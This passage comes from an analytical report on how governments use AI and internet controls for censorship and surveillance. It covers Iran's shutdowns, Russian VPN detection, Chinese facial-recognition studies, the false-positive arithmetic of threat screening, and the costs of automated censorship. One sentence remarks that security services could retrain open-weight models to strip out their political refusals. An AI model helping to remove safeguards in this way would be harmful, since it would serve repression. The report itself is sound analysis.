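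The shutdown lasted 20 days. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), Freedom House's yearly review of internet freedom, reports that the authorities killed thousands of people during the crackdown and imprisoned around 50,000. Some estimates of the deaths reach 30,000. With so much violence at the same time, it is hard to tell how much the blackout itself did to stop the protests.

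None of this required AI. One state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, carries most of Iran's international traffic, so the council could cut the country off by giving that company an order. The government had already imposed a near-total blackout for about six days in November 2019.

From 17 January the authorities let people back online, but only to services on an approved list (a whitelist). Google Search started working again while most of the internet stayed blocked. Filterwatch says officials chose the services by hand. Whitelisting makes AI less useful to a censor because the filter blocks every site that isn't on the list, so nobody has to work out whether an unfamiliar one is harmful.

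The authorities also whitelisted people, giving officials and loyalists "white SIM cards" with unrestricted access. In Global Voices' *Iran’s digital prison was built with the help of Russians* (2026), the digital rights specialist Amir Rashidi said that earlier whitelists had covered particular SIM cards and websites, but that the authorities were now building whitelists into the network itself. The article also cites a report that Russia had helped Iran manage connections this way.

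The blackout initially hit the government's supporters too. Factnameh's *Who Had Access to the Internet During the Shutdown?* tracked 48 Iranian channels, including newspapers and outlets tied to the military. Their combined output fell from more than 5,000 posts a day to about 340 on 9 January. One week later it was about 1,000.

Some people found ways around the shutdown. Volunteers shared Starlink satellite connections with thousands of others, and once the domestic network was working again, a messaging app that ran on it served at least hundreds of thousands of people. By 12 February, traffic had recovered to only 59% of its earlier level.

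### The wartime shutdown and paid access

On 28 February, as the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, the Iranian government again cut most people off from the internet. The shutdown lasted about 88 days and was the longest nationwide one that Freedom House has recorded.

Officials said the shutdown was protecting the country from attack. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) questions this, because the communications minister later said about 500 communications sites were attacked anyway. The shutdown might have prevented more damage, but the war can't explain January's restrictions, which came before it.

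During the war, mobile operators began selling "Internet Pro", a service meant for certain professionals and businesses. It cost five times as much as an ordinary connection, and subscribers had to agree to surveillance. One user told the news agency AFP that he paid about $11 for 50 gigabytes, according to Arab News' *After months of blackout, Iran gives Internet to select few*. DW reported that many subscribers still needed a VPN for Instagram, X and YouTube.

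Everyone else had to use the black market. For *The price of access* (2026), Payande interviewed ten business owners, technicians and ordinary users in Iran. Before the war, getting around the filters cost about 100,000 rials per gigabyte. During the war, sellers charged 4–7 million rials for connection settings that gave access to the open internet. Payande found that ordinary VPNs cost 2–2.5 times as much as before, while Iranians interviewed for Euronews' *Tehran's tiered internet leaves most Iranians in the dark 82 days on* (2026) described increases of up to 12 times. Ten interviews can't establish a national price, but both accounts describe a much heavier version of the friction that China's Great Firewall imposes.

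AI did help with propaganda. According to ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026), official Iranian accounts on X turned to provocative, often AI-generated posts, which got hundreds of millions of views in the first weeks of the war. The government's larger advantage was that its accounts could post while most Iranians could not contradict them.

### Why Iran reconnected

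The government ended the shutdown after an open dispute inside the state. On 12 May President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a committee on internet policy, which voted 9–2 on 25 May to restore access. The next day, a court suspended the committee after four people complained that it was illegal, but the reconnection went ahead. An aide to the president defended the decision to reconnect by publishing a poll in which only 8.2% of respondents wanted to keep the restrictions as they were.

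Access remained poor, and by 28 May international traffic was about 60% of its level before the January shutdown. Filterwatch believes the authorities reopened the gateways but kept capacity low, so that automatic monitors would show a recovery while people still struggled to load pages.

Pressure on users has continued, but most still get around the blocks. Filterwatch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 74.4% of internet users said they used circumvention tools, compared with 78.6% a year earlier. Some 71.5% used foreign social media, and only 24% used Iranian platforms alone. The true figures may be higher, since the communications ministry commissioned the 2026 survey and some respondents may have hidden their use of these tools.

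In July the intelligence ministry published a list of "hostile" media outlets and influential people. Anyone who sends them a video can now face five to ten years in prison. The threat of prison makes people afraid to share evidence of a crackdown even when they have a working connection, and creating that fear takes only a law and a few prosecutions.

The policy dispute continued into the autumn. In early September, lawmakers received a bill to increase censorship and limit access, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*. That month the first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, argued that filtering weakens the state's security because it drives so many people to VPNs (Vesti.az, *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*). *Iranian Regime’s Parliament Moves to Tighten Internet Controls* (Galestan, 2026) reported that a parliamentary committee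 was considering tighter controls at the end of October. Galestan writes for an exiled opposition group but was citing the Tehran newspaper Etemad.

### Cameras and Iran's dress rules

Iran's best-known use of AI against its citizens is to enforce the rule that women must cover their hair. Police announced in April 2023 that they would use cameras to identify women who broke it. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that the authorities had installed facial recognition at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran and were using drones to watch for violations elsewhere.

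The mission also described Nazer, a phone app that police and approved members of the public use to report cars carrying women with uncovered hair. The user enters the number plate, the owner receives a warning by text, and the police may impound the car. The app can work without facial recognition because a person spots the woman and the vehicle register identifies the owner.

Despite these measures, many women in Tehran went out with their hair uncovered in 2025, and the government held back a stricter law that parliament had already passed. This suggests that better identification achieves little when too many people break a rule for the government to punish them all. It isn't evidence that the cameras are inaccurate, because a woman they identify correctly may still refuse to cover her hair.

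### Russia's new powers

Between 2020 and 2023, Russian internet providers had to install filtering equipment, known by its Russian initials TSPU, that the regulator Roskomnadzor controls. The equipment inspects passing traffic and can block, slow or redirect it, as Re: Russia explains. The government has since added new legal powers and improved the equipment's ability to detect VPNs.

The table lists the main steps. The date for VLESS, a method of disguising VPN traffic, comes from bne IntelliNews' *Russia's VPN crackdown disrupts banks, marketplaces and government services*, and the other dates come from Vesteinsson.

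| Date | What changed | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The government creates a register of services that providers should keep online during shutdowns | None needed |
| November 2025 | Roskomnadzor gains wider powers to censor in response to "external information influences" | None needed |
| November 2025 | Authorities restrict mobile internet in parts of Ulyanovsk region until the war in Ukraine ends | None needed |
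| December 2025 | Filters become able to detect VLESS | Possibly helpful |
| February 2026 | A law lets the Federal Security Service (FSB) order shutdowns once the president issues a decree | None needed |
| March 2026 | Moscow has a 19-day mobile internet shutdown | None needed |
| March 2026 | Authorities reportedly tell providers to bar people who use VPNs | Possibly helpful |
| May 2026 | Authorities shut down mobile internet across the country around the Victory Day holiday | None needed |

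Officials have often justified mobile shutdowns as a defence against Ukrainian drones, which can use mobile networks to navigate. Vesteinsson objects that the February law effectively lets Vladimir Putin shut down the internet for any reason.

The register, Russia's version of a whitelist, includes state media, the social network VK and the state-owned messenger Max. People who want to send messages during a shutdown therefore have a strong reason to install Max, even if they distrust it. But the system isn't reliable. In May 2026, people reported that even registered services had stopped working.

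Russia is also extending SORM, an older monitoring system under which telecoms companies must store users' communications and give them to the security services on demand. According to Mediazona's *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026), the FSB told several large banks in February 2026 to install it, on the grounds that their apps let people exchange messages. AI could help the FSB search the data, but the FSB gets the data through its legal power over the companies.

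### How well does AI find VPNs?

VPN detection is the clearest case of AI in Russian censorship. A VPN encrypts its traffic, so a filter can't read where the user is going. But the size and timing of the data packets may still form a recognisable pattern, which machine learning is good at finding. A unit of Roskomnadzor has confirmed that it uses AI to detect and block VPNs, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Continues Creation of Sovereign National Internet*.

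The regulator also planned to spend 2.27 billion roubles in 2026 on filtering with machine learning, CyberInsider reported, citing documents seen by Forbes Russia. That is a fairly small part of the effort. In TechRadar's *Russia’s battle against VPNs is entering a new phase*, the head of an industry group said that censors would have 60 billion roubles to block VPNs between 2025 and 2027, an average of 20 billion a year. CyberInsider adds that Russian agencies must report on their adoption of AI, which gives them a reason to use the label loosely.

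The filters produce many false positives. By March 2026 people across Russia were complaining that they couldn't reach ordinary websites and payment services. An expert quoted by bne IntelliNews explains that the equipment sometimes restricts normal traffic that behaves like a VPN. In April a filtering test at a communications hub in Novosibirsk slowed nearly all traffic.

The equipment also can't always handle the volume of traffic, so blocked sites sometimes become accessible, and on the night of 22 March the system temporarily broke down. The government plans to replace it with one that has more capacity. Better AI would not fix the lack of capacity by itself, and more complex analysis could make it worse.

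Russia's official success rates for blocking VPNs are hard to interpret. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Ramps Up Internet Censorship* reported in 2024 that the government aimed to use machine learning to block 96% of civilian VPN use by 2030. The regulator's technical centre said it had already blocked 90% of civilian VPNs in 2023. By 2025 the target for 2030 was 92%, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie argues that such vague goals let agencies claim they spent the money properly whatever the result. Blocking 90% of VPN services would also have little effect if most users moved to the remaining 10%.

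The Carnegie Endowment concludes that even this spending has not defeated VPNs. Russian programmers who emigrated have built many of the newer ones, and they usually release an update soon after each attempt to block them. AI has probably helped the regulator detect new ways of disguising VPN traffic, but developers still get around the blocks. If the filters fail at a sensitive moment, the government can still switch off mobile internet.

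### Kyrgyzstan's monopoly by decree

Kyrgyzstan centralised its international internet connections within weeks. In July 2025 the government nationalised the telecommunications company ElKat, and later that month President Sadyr Japarov ordered all internet providers to route their international traffic through it. The monopoly began in August. It was supposed to last a year, but when the year ended the authorities proposed extending it.

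The decree gave the Kyrgyz government one place from which to monitor, filter or cut off all the country's foreign traffic. Iran's January shutdown shows what such a gateway makes possible. The decree doesn't show how much the Kyrgyz authorities have used theirs, and they may still need to buy equipment or train staff. AI might later help them analyse the traffic, but it played no part in creating the monopoly.

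### India's three-hour rule

Elected governments also shut down the internet. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 65 shutdowns in India in 2025, compared with 19 in Russia and 11 in Iran. These counts don't measure severity, since a local outage and a national blackout can each count as one.

In February 2026 the Indian government also cut the time social media platforms have to obey removal orders, from 36 hours to three. The same rules require prominent labels on AI-generated content, which the government presents as a way to protect people from deception. But the shorter deadline applies to any content the authorities flag, whether or not AI produced it.

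Critics fear that officials will use the rule against journalism and satire. The three-hour deadline leaves little time to check whether an order is justified, so platforms, like those in China, have good reason to delete too much and automate more of the work. AI was part of the justification for the rule, and platforms may use it to comply, but the government's power to demand removal comes from the law.

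Indian courts have so far allowed the government considerable power to have online content removed. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to Sahyog, a government portal through which officials send removal requests. X had argued that the portal bypassed the safeguards in India's law on blocking content. The ruling predates the three-hour limit, so it did not settle whether that limit is lawful.

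Mexico has had a similar problem with a narrower law. The state of San Luis Potosí banned the deliberate spread of AI-generated disinformation, with an exception for journalism. In May 2026, authorities used it to arrest two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated.

### Pressure on speech in the United States

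US federal agents extensively surveilled online activists who organised against immigration enforcement in Minnesota, and the government prosecuted online journalists who covered the protests, according to Vesteinsson. Officials say they are protecting agents from threats and obstruction, while critics say the government is punishing lawful speech. Vesteinsson does not attribute the surveillance to AI. Police in Tennessee did not need AI to jail a man for 37 days over a Facebook meme about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk.

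The government's screening of foreign students is more closely tied to AI. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search student visa holders' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. The department described its policy as a matter of national security. Three labour unions sued in October 2025, arguing that the monitoring made their members afraid to speak.

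A related case suggests that people did much of the early work of identifying targets, though AI could let officials search far more accounts. In September 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. A government witness had testified that analysts worked from a list of more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of activists.

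US federal rules on the politics of AI models apply only to what the government buys. A July 2025 executive order told agencies to use LLMs that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and criticised models that promote diversity, equity and inclusion. The White House says taxpayers shouldn't pay for biased models. Critics reply that officials will decide what counts as neutral, and that companies may change their public models to keep government contracts. The order is much weaker than China's rules, because a company that ignores it loses federal customers but can still offer its chatbot to everyone else.

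AI matters most in the dispute over what the government may do with models it has bought. Anthropic would not allow the Defense Department to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and said it had no interest in illegal surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, he said, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

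In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures in March, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. These early rulings concerned how the government may treat a supplier that disagrees with it. They did not decide whether the government may use AI to analyse Americans' data on a large scale.

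## Does AI make authoritarian governments harder to remove?

Facial recognition has probably reduced local protest in China. There is much less evidence on whether AI makes the government harder to remove. Researchers can compare protests across hundreds of Chinese cities, but they have only one national government to observe, and it has not fallen. Authoritarian governments can also lose power through coups, splits among their leaders or defeat in war, which studies of street protest don't cover.

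### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best causal evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers identified 28,023 contracts that police and other security bodies had signed with facial recognition companies, out of almost 3 million Chinese government purchase contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers also collected 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news reports.

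In the quarter after unrest, police bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras to go with it. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer people, and more of the recruits had desk jobs. This suggests that police meant to use the software, but doesn't show that it worked.

A simple comparison of cities would be misleading here. Because police buy facial recognition where people protest, the software could look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem:

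1. They took 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and wind speed, and had a statistical program pick the combinations that best predicted unrest. Local weather mattered mainly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China.
2. They used these combinations to predict how much unrest the weather would produce in each prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) in each quarter.
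3. They checked whether the same kind of weather produced less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition.

Raising the stock of facial recognition from average to fairly high (one standard deviation above average) cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both facial recognition and cameras cut it by half or more. Cameras without the software made no clear difference.

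The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Although the weather is random, police purchases are not, and a department that buys facial recognition may recruit more informants at the same time. To test for this kind of problem, the researchers looked at AI bought by public bodies outside security, such as hospitals and schools, and found no clear effect on unrest. Accounting for past police hiring also hardly changed the estimate. The effect is therefore unlikely to exist simply because well-run or rich cities had less unrest, but some other police measure could still explain part of it.

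Another weakness is the measure of unrest. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. Censorship could also have hidden episodes in the cities with the strictest police. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats. But King and colleagues found that censors on social media removed posts about protests most, which fits poorly with the first part of that reply, although censors may treat news reports differently.

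A newer study, the August 2026 conference paper *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, found a similar pattern. It combines data on 136,330 protests with a map of surveillance cameras, built for the study by running image recognition on 8.2 million street-view photographs. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on the number of protests in a city. They reduced protests within about 200 metres, but some of those protests may have moved a street or two away.

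This is a correlation, and it relies on purchase records for facial recognition, as the earlier study did. But the two studies count protests differently and still agree on a fairly specific point, that cameras have little effect on protests across a city until software can identify the faces.

The newer paper suggests that police use those names to stop organisers before a protest grows. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests* describes something similar in Russia, where Moscow police reportedly use facial recognition to arrest people who may be on their way to a demonstration, and to find others at home afterwards. Some tools detect protests instead of identifying people. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* describes one that the camera maker Dahua launched in 2021, though it is not known which police forces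 use it.

A government that prevents protests has less need to beat or shoot protesters. Martin Beraja told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that autocracies may therefore come to look less violent (*How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, 2024). *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) shows in a mathematical model that preventive repression also makes protest less predictable. Intuitively, if the police stop the protests they can see coming, the ones that still happen are mostly those they didn't foresee.

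*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the China Dissent Monitor, a project whose count of protests in China has kept rising as surveillance has spread. People protest over unpaid wages, seized land, pollution and corrupt local officials. This doesn't contradict the two statistical studies, because facial recognition could prevent some protests while a growing number of grievances caused others. But it shows that one of the world's largest surveillance systems has not stopped people from gathering. Most of these protesters want their wages or their land, though, and a government can survive many such protests.

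### Does repression pay for better AI?

Beraja and colleagues also found that police purchases helped the companies that made the software. They followed companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years, these companies had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of the extra products were for businesses such as shops. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

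The researchers conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other. Unrest leads police to buy AI, the sales help companies improve it, and better AI helps police prevent unrest. If so, the common belief that dictatorships fall behind in advanced technology may be wrong for technologies that help them stay in power.

The evidence for the whole loop is weaker than the evidence for its parts. A count of new products doesn't measure how good they are, and the researchers did not test whether the extra software made police better at preventing protest. They studied only facial recognition companies, so they can't tell whether the contracts drew money and engineers away from other kinds of AI. They also say AI is not the main source of China's political stability.

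China's exports of AI surveillance tools could matter more than the tools' effect inside China. Carrozza and colleagues point out that China's surveillance rests on neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations that took decades to build. A government without such a network can now buy some of the same abilities as a package. They therefore expect AI to help governments that are becoming authoritarian more than governments that are already authoritarian. This is plausible, but they don't measure whether the packages work as well without a local network.

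### The calibration dilemma

Recognising a known face is much easier than predicting which of a million people will become a threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI recognises faces well, but argue that using it to predict threats forces rulers into a "calibration dilemma", in which a low threshold for treating someone as a threat leads them to punish and anger innocent people, while a high one leads them to miss opponents who are still organising.

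The paper predicts that governments will swing between tighter and looser controls, a pattern it calls "threshold whiplash". Officials tighten controls around a sensitive date or event, people get angry, and the leadership then loosens the controls and tries to repair the damage with propaganda.

They argue that better software won't end the dilemma, because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour, and officials distort the data. The next part works through the arithmetic of rare threats.

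People change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for. They invent slang, take different routes, move to private chats or leave their phones at home. The system was trained on how people behaved before, so it gets worse with time. How much worse depends on how people evade it. Censors can label new slang and retrain a filter within a day or so, as some platforms already do, but they have nothing to label when people leave their phones at home.

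Officials distort data to help their careers. A local official has reason to hide alerts when the leadership wants stability, and to report more of them when it wants vigilance. Companies also overstate the reliability of the systems they sell. In an interview for Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Margaret Roberts said that AI might let rulers rely less on people whose interests differ from their own. That would work best with data that reaches the capital directly, such as camera footage. If the data comes from a county's report on its own performance, AI will process the county's exaggerations faster but won't correct them.

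### Can repeated checks find rare targets?

In the earlier example, a test screens a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99% of the time about both threats and innocent people. It flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of its flags is correct.

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this. That is true of a single test with a fixed accuracy, but a government can test the flagged people again. Suppose that it adds a second and a third check, each also right 99% of the time, and acts only against people whom every check flags:

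| Checks passed through | Innocent people flagged | Real threats flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | about 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| Two | about 100 | 9.8 | 9% |
| Three | about 1 | 9.7 | 91% |

After three checks, the government has lost very few of the real threats and nearly all of the false alarms are gone.

Each check also covers far fewer people than the one before, from a million in the first to about 10,000 in the second and about 110 in the third. Until recently, a person had to do the second check. At an hour per file, 10,000 files would take one officer about five years of full-time work. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect human review to create this kind of bottleneck. An LLM could read the same files far more quickly, leaving the officer only the third check, which would take about three weeks.

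The table's figures are correct only if the checks make independent errors, meaning that the second check is no more likely to be wrong about someone the first check got wrong than about anybody else. If the second check instead repeats half of the first check's errors, 5,000 innocent people remain flagged after two checks. If the third repeats half of those, 2,500 remain. Even if each new check repeats only one error in ten, 100 innocent people rather than one remain flagged after the third check, and only about 9% of the government's flags are correct.

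LLMs clearly make checks cheaper, but it is much less clear that they make those checks independent of each other. If one model classifies a sarcastic post as sincere, a second model given the same post may make the same mistake, especially if both were trained on similar text. Using different evidence, such as a phone's location or a person's messages, helps more than using a different model.

Even different kinds of evidence can support the same wrong conclusion. Suppose a commuter changes trains at a station where there is a protest. Face recognition and her phone's location data both correctly place her there, but a system that treats presence as a sign of protest would mistake both for evidence that she was protesting.

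Chinese LLMs may have an additional problem with political files. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Doubao refused to label many requests to mobilise people, and Roberts told Truex that DeepSeek sometimes refuses to analyse Chinese legal documents or gets them wrong. A security service could probably get around this by retraining a downloadable model. Jennifer Pan pointed out in the same interview that anyone with a model's weights can remove some of its political restrictions.

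A harder problem is that a person's file may not show whether they will protest. In Kuran's model of protest, the second person in the town protests only if the first does, and the second person's messages could be the same either way. Adding more checks can't reliably identify a threat that depends on what somebody else does later.

Low-cost AI review therefore weakens the dilemma most when police want to establish a fact, such as whether two photographs show the same man or who runs a banned chat group. It helps much less when they want to predict who would join a protest.

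### The health codes and the White Paper protests

Anastasopoulos and Lian base much of their case on China's controls during the Covid pandemic. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which could affect whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public place or leave home. Some people got a red code by mistake and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

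In 2022, officials reportedly used red health codes to keep customers of several rural banks in Henan from attending a protest. The customers were trying to withdraw their money after a corruption scandal. A demonstration over the frozen accounts still took place that July and ended in violence.

The Henan case shows how easily officials can misuse a system built for something else, and how such misuse can destroy trust in it. But it is poor evidence for the calibration dilemma, because the officials weren't predicting anything. They apparently knew whom they wanted to stop and used red codes to do it, so a more accurate system would not have protected the depositors.

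The larger test came that autumn. In October a man named Peng hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge condemning the Covid rules and calling for freedom and the right to vote. In November people in several cities joined the White Paper protests, named after the blank sheets many of them held up. They were the largest street demonstrations in China since 1989, according to The Record's *China's tech weapons roll in to quell demonstrations, identify protesters*. On 7 December the government dropped many of its Covid restrictions, while police detained or pressured some of the protesters.

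Anastasopoulos and Lian describe this as threshold whiplash. Years of rigid controls had built up anger, and a surveillance system designed to find individuals couldn't handle so many people at once. The protests show that heavy surveillance can fail to prevent a national movement, and this one may have helped change a major policy. They also mention economic and administrative strain, so the protests were probably not the only reason for the change.

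Prediction errors are harder to blame for the protests. Most people under lockdown were there because the government had closed their building or city, and an app that made no mistakes would have left them just as angry. Pan told Truex that people protested because the lockdowns disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. A system that wrongly flags 1% of people may never provoke similar protests.

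Surveillance also seems to have been more useful to the government once the protests had begun. According to The Record, the authorities ended them with human and automated censorship, location tracking and facial recognition. Since the government dropped the hated rules at about the same time, no one can say how much the technology contributed. The government did not fall. Iran's government also survived in January 2026, when its cameras failed to keep people off the streets and it relied on mass killing instead.

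### How fear spoils the data

Rulers also need to know what people think, and repression makes that harder to find out. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI would not solve this old problem and could make it worse. They were responding to the historian Yuval Harari, who had suggested that AI could turn centralized information from a dictatorship's main weakness into its main advantage.

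They argue that a model trained on manipulated statistics and on data from people who hide their opinions will reproduce those distortions. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose the errors. An authoritarian government may act on a biased prediction, collect data that its own action has distorted, and then train the next version of the model on that data. Farrell (2023) later admitted in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that the essay's claims were plausible but untested.

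The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of the argument. Farrell writes that Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that the AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises. Self-censorship gives the model fewer examples to learn from, so when people start to speak openly in a crisis, much of their language is new to it.

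Adding more Chinese posts made almost no difference to the model because people had censored those too, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) describe this as one half of a two-way flow, in which propaganda from authoritarian countries affects AI in democracies and free speech in democracies helps train AI for repression.

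Law doubts that foreign posts can make up for the speech missing in China, partly because people there use coded language that rarely appears abroad. Both accounts can be right if foreign posts narrow the gap without closing it. Law suggests that Chinese people on Western platforms should write plainly, so that censors can't learn the codes from them.

LLMs may have reduced the data problem since Yang's test. A company's own classifier learns mainly from posts on its platform, but an LLM learns from much of the internet, including a good deal of uncensored Chinese. It may recognise a call for Xi Jinping to resign even if no one has posted one on Weibo for years. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more data, more computing power and new algorithms are not enough to solve the problem, but his own results suggest that data from freer places is an exception, and LLMs are already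 trained on such data. It would help a censor recognise dissent, but it wouldn't show the government how many people in Sichuan privately share that dissent.

Some governments also try to learn what people think through petitions and opinion polls that only officials may read. These methods don't depend on AI, so a ruler with poor AI may still be informed about public opinion. One reader replied to Farrell that the Communist Party has governed China since 1949 without especially good information about what people think.

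A badly informed ruler can also do enormous harm and stay in power. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models how repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, who then chooses loyal advisers over competent ones and makes worse decisions. The paper's examples include Mao's Great Leap Forward, which did not bring down the government. Spoiled data may therefore make an authoritarian government more dangerous without making it easier to remove.

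### Known suspects and tolerated mistakes

A government can avoid much of the calibration dilemma by watching fewer people. Suppose that eight of the ten real threats are among 1,000 people the police already have files on. The 99% test will correctly flag about eight people and wrongly flag about ten, so nearly half of its flags will be correct after a single check. Roberts told Truex that China has moved in this direction by collecting data on people with a history of dissent and trying to stop them before they act.

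This method misses the two people without files. That may not matter much if protests need experienced organisers, and the statistical studies suggest that stopping known people reduces protest. It matters more for a movement like the White Paper protests, which people who had never protested could join by holding up a sheet of paper.

A government may also not mind punishing innocent people. Pan argues that Chinese officials accept many false positives to avoid false negatives, and mentions mass internment as an example. Such officials might question or detain all 10,000 innocent people in the earlier example rather than risk missing one of the ten. The dilemma limits a ruler only if false positives hurt the ruler politically.

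The backlash against errors that harm innocent people depends on who those people are. In Xinjiang, the government has combined biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor Uyghurs, according to Carrozza and colleagues. Mistakes there mostly harm a minority, and other citizens may never hear about them. Many people in China also support facial recognition because they believe it reduces crime. Pan doubts there will be much backlash while most people notice safer streets and only a few suffer from the errors.

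More accurate AI could reduce the backlash further, as Roberts pointed out. If police detain 100 innocent people in a city instead of 10,000, fewer families will have a grievance, and other residents will more easily believe that those who disappear must have done something wrong.

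## How quickly has consolidation moved so far?

Some parts of consolidation have moved much faster than others. Chinese platforms now delete some posts within seconds, and dozens of Chinese local governments were using a new AI model less than two months after its release. Selling filtering systems abroad has taken years. Governments have usually taken longest to gain control of the institutions that can restrain them, such as courts, parliaments and independent media, and AI has had little to do with that so far.

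### Deleting posts

The best measurements of how fast Chinese censors work were made when people still did most of the reading. *The Velocity of Censorship* (2013) was, as far as the researchers knew, the first study to time deletions on the microblogging site Weibo in minutes. The researchers followed a connected group of users who tended to post about sensitive topics, checking repeatedly which posts had disappeared.

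Nearly 30% of deletions happened 5–30 minutes after posting and up to 90% within a day, according to the summary of this research in *Toward automatic censorship detection in microblogs* (2014). The sample may overstate how quickly censors deleted ordinary users' posts, because a platform has good reason to watch repeat offenders closely.

For clear violations, that delay has probably shrunk to the seconds that Ryan and colleagues report. Doubtful posts still have to wait for a person, so their delay depends on the length of the queue. The size of the reduction is uncertain without a new measurement like the one from 2013.

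Even a rough improvement in how quickly censors delete posts would matter a great deal. If a post about a protest gains 100 readers a minute, it will reach 3,000 people in half an hour but only about eight in five seconds. The real difference could be larger, because early readers pass a post on. In 2013 Weibo's censors sometimes had to delete a whole chain of reposts of one message, and deleting the original within seconds can stop such a chain from forming.

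### What a reviewer costs and what a model costs

Human censorship in China is cheap. In the 100 job advertisements that Ryan and colleagues studied, the most common pay for a content reviewer was 3,000–6,000 yuan a month, or about US$420–840. To compare this with the cost of an LLM, we need several assumptions:

- The reviewer earns 4,500 yuan a month, works 22 days and checks 10,000 posts a day, the number that a reviewer at a search engine gave in 2024.
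- The posts are text only. Each is 200 tokens long, or roughly 300 Chinese characters (a token is a word or part of a word, and developers charge by the token).
- With every post, the model also reads 800 tokens of rules. It answers with a 20-token label.
- The model costs 2 yuan per million tokens read and 3 yuan per million written. This is close to what DeepSeek charged for its V3.2 model in late 2025, and newer models may be cheaper.
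- The model and the reviewer are equally accurate, and neither has any other costs, such as office space or engineers.

The reviewer checks 220,000 posts a month, at a cost of about 20 yuan per 1,000 posts. For the same 1,000 posts, the model reads a million tokens and writes 20,000, which costs 2.06 yuan, or about a tenth as much.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Costs are in yuan per 1,000 posts.

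| Change | Reviewer | Model | Reviewer's cost divided by model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2.1 | 10 |
| Pay is 3,000 yuan a month | 14 | 2.1 | 7 |
| Pay is 6,000 yuan a month | 27 | 2.1 | 13 |
| Reviewer checks only 1,000 posts a day | 205 | 2.1 | 99 |
| Model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each label | 20 | 5.1 | 4 |
| Rules take up 8,000 tokens | 20 | 16.5 | 1.2 |
| A person rechecks one post in ten | 20 | 4.1 | 5 |

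The cost comparison depends most on the reviewer's speed. A reviewer who checks 10,000 posts a day has only a few seconds for each, which may be enough to spot a banned face but not to understand a long complaint about a local official. If each post takes half a minute, the model is about a hundred times cheaper. The length of the rules matters almost as much, because longer rules make the model more expensive to use, though developers often charge much less for text that is the same in every request.

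The assumption that the model is as accurate as a person could matter more than any number in the table. If the government fined a company 1 million yuan for a single post that the model missed and a person would have caught, the fine would cancel the savings on about 54 million posts. A platform with 100 million posts a day would recover that money in about half a day, while a small site with 100,000 posts a day would need about 18 months. Large companies can therefore take more risks with automation, unless the government threatens to close them down.

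Human reviewers were affordable before AI, too. *Toward automatic censorship detection in microblogs* cites an estimate that Weibo would have needed up to 4,200 of them working eight-hour shifts. At 4,500 yuan a month each, they would cost about 19 million yuan (US$2.6 million) a month. A company as large as Weibo could pay that, so the Chinese government didn't have to wait for cheap AI to get its rules enforced. Lower costs probably matter more to small Chinese companies and to governments in countries where reviewers earn more.

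### From a model's release to official use

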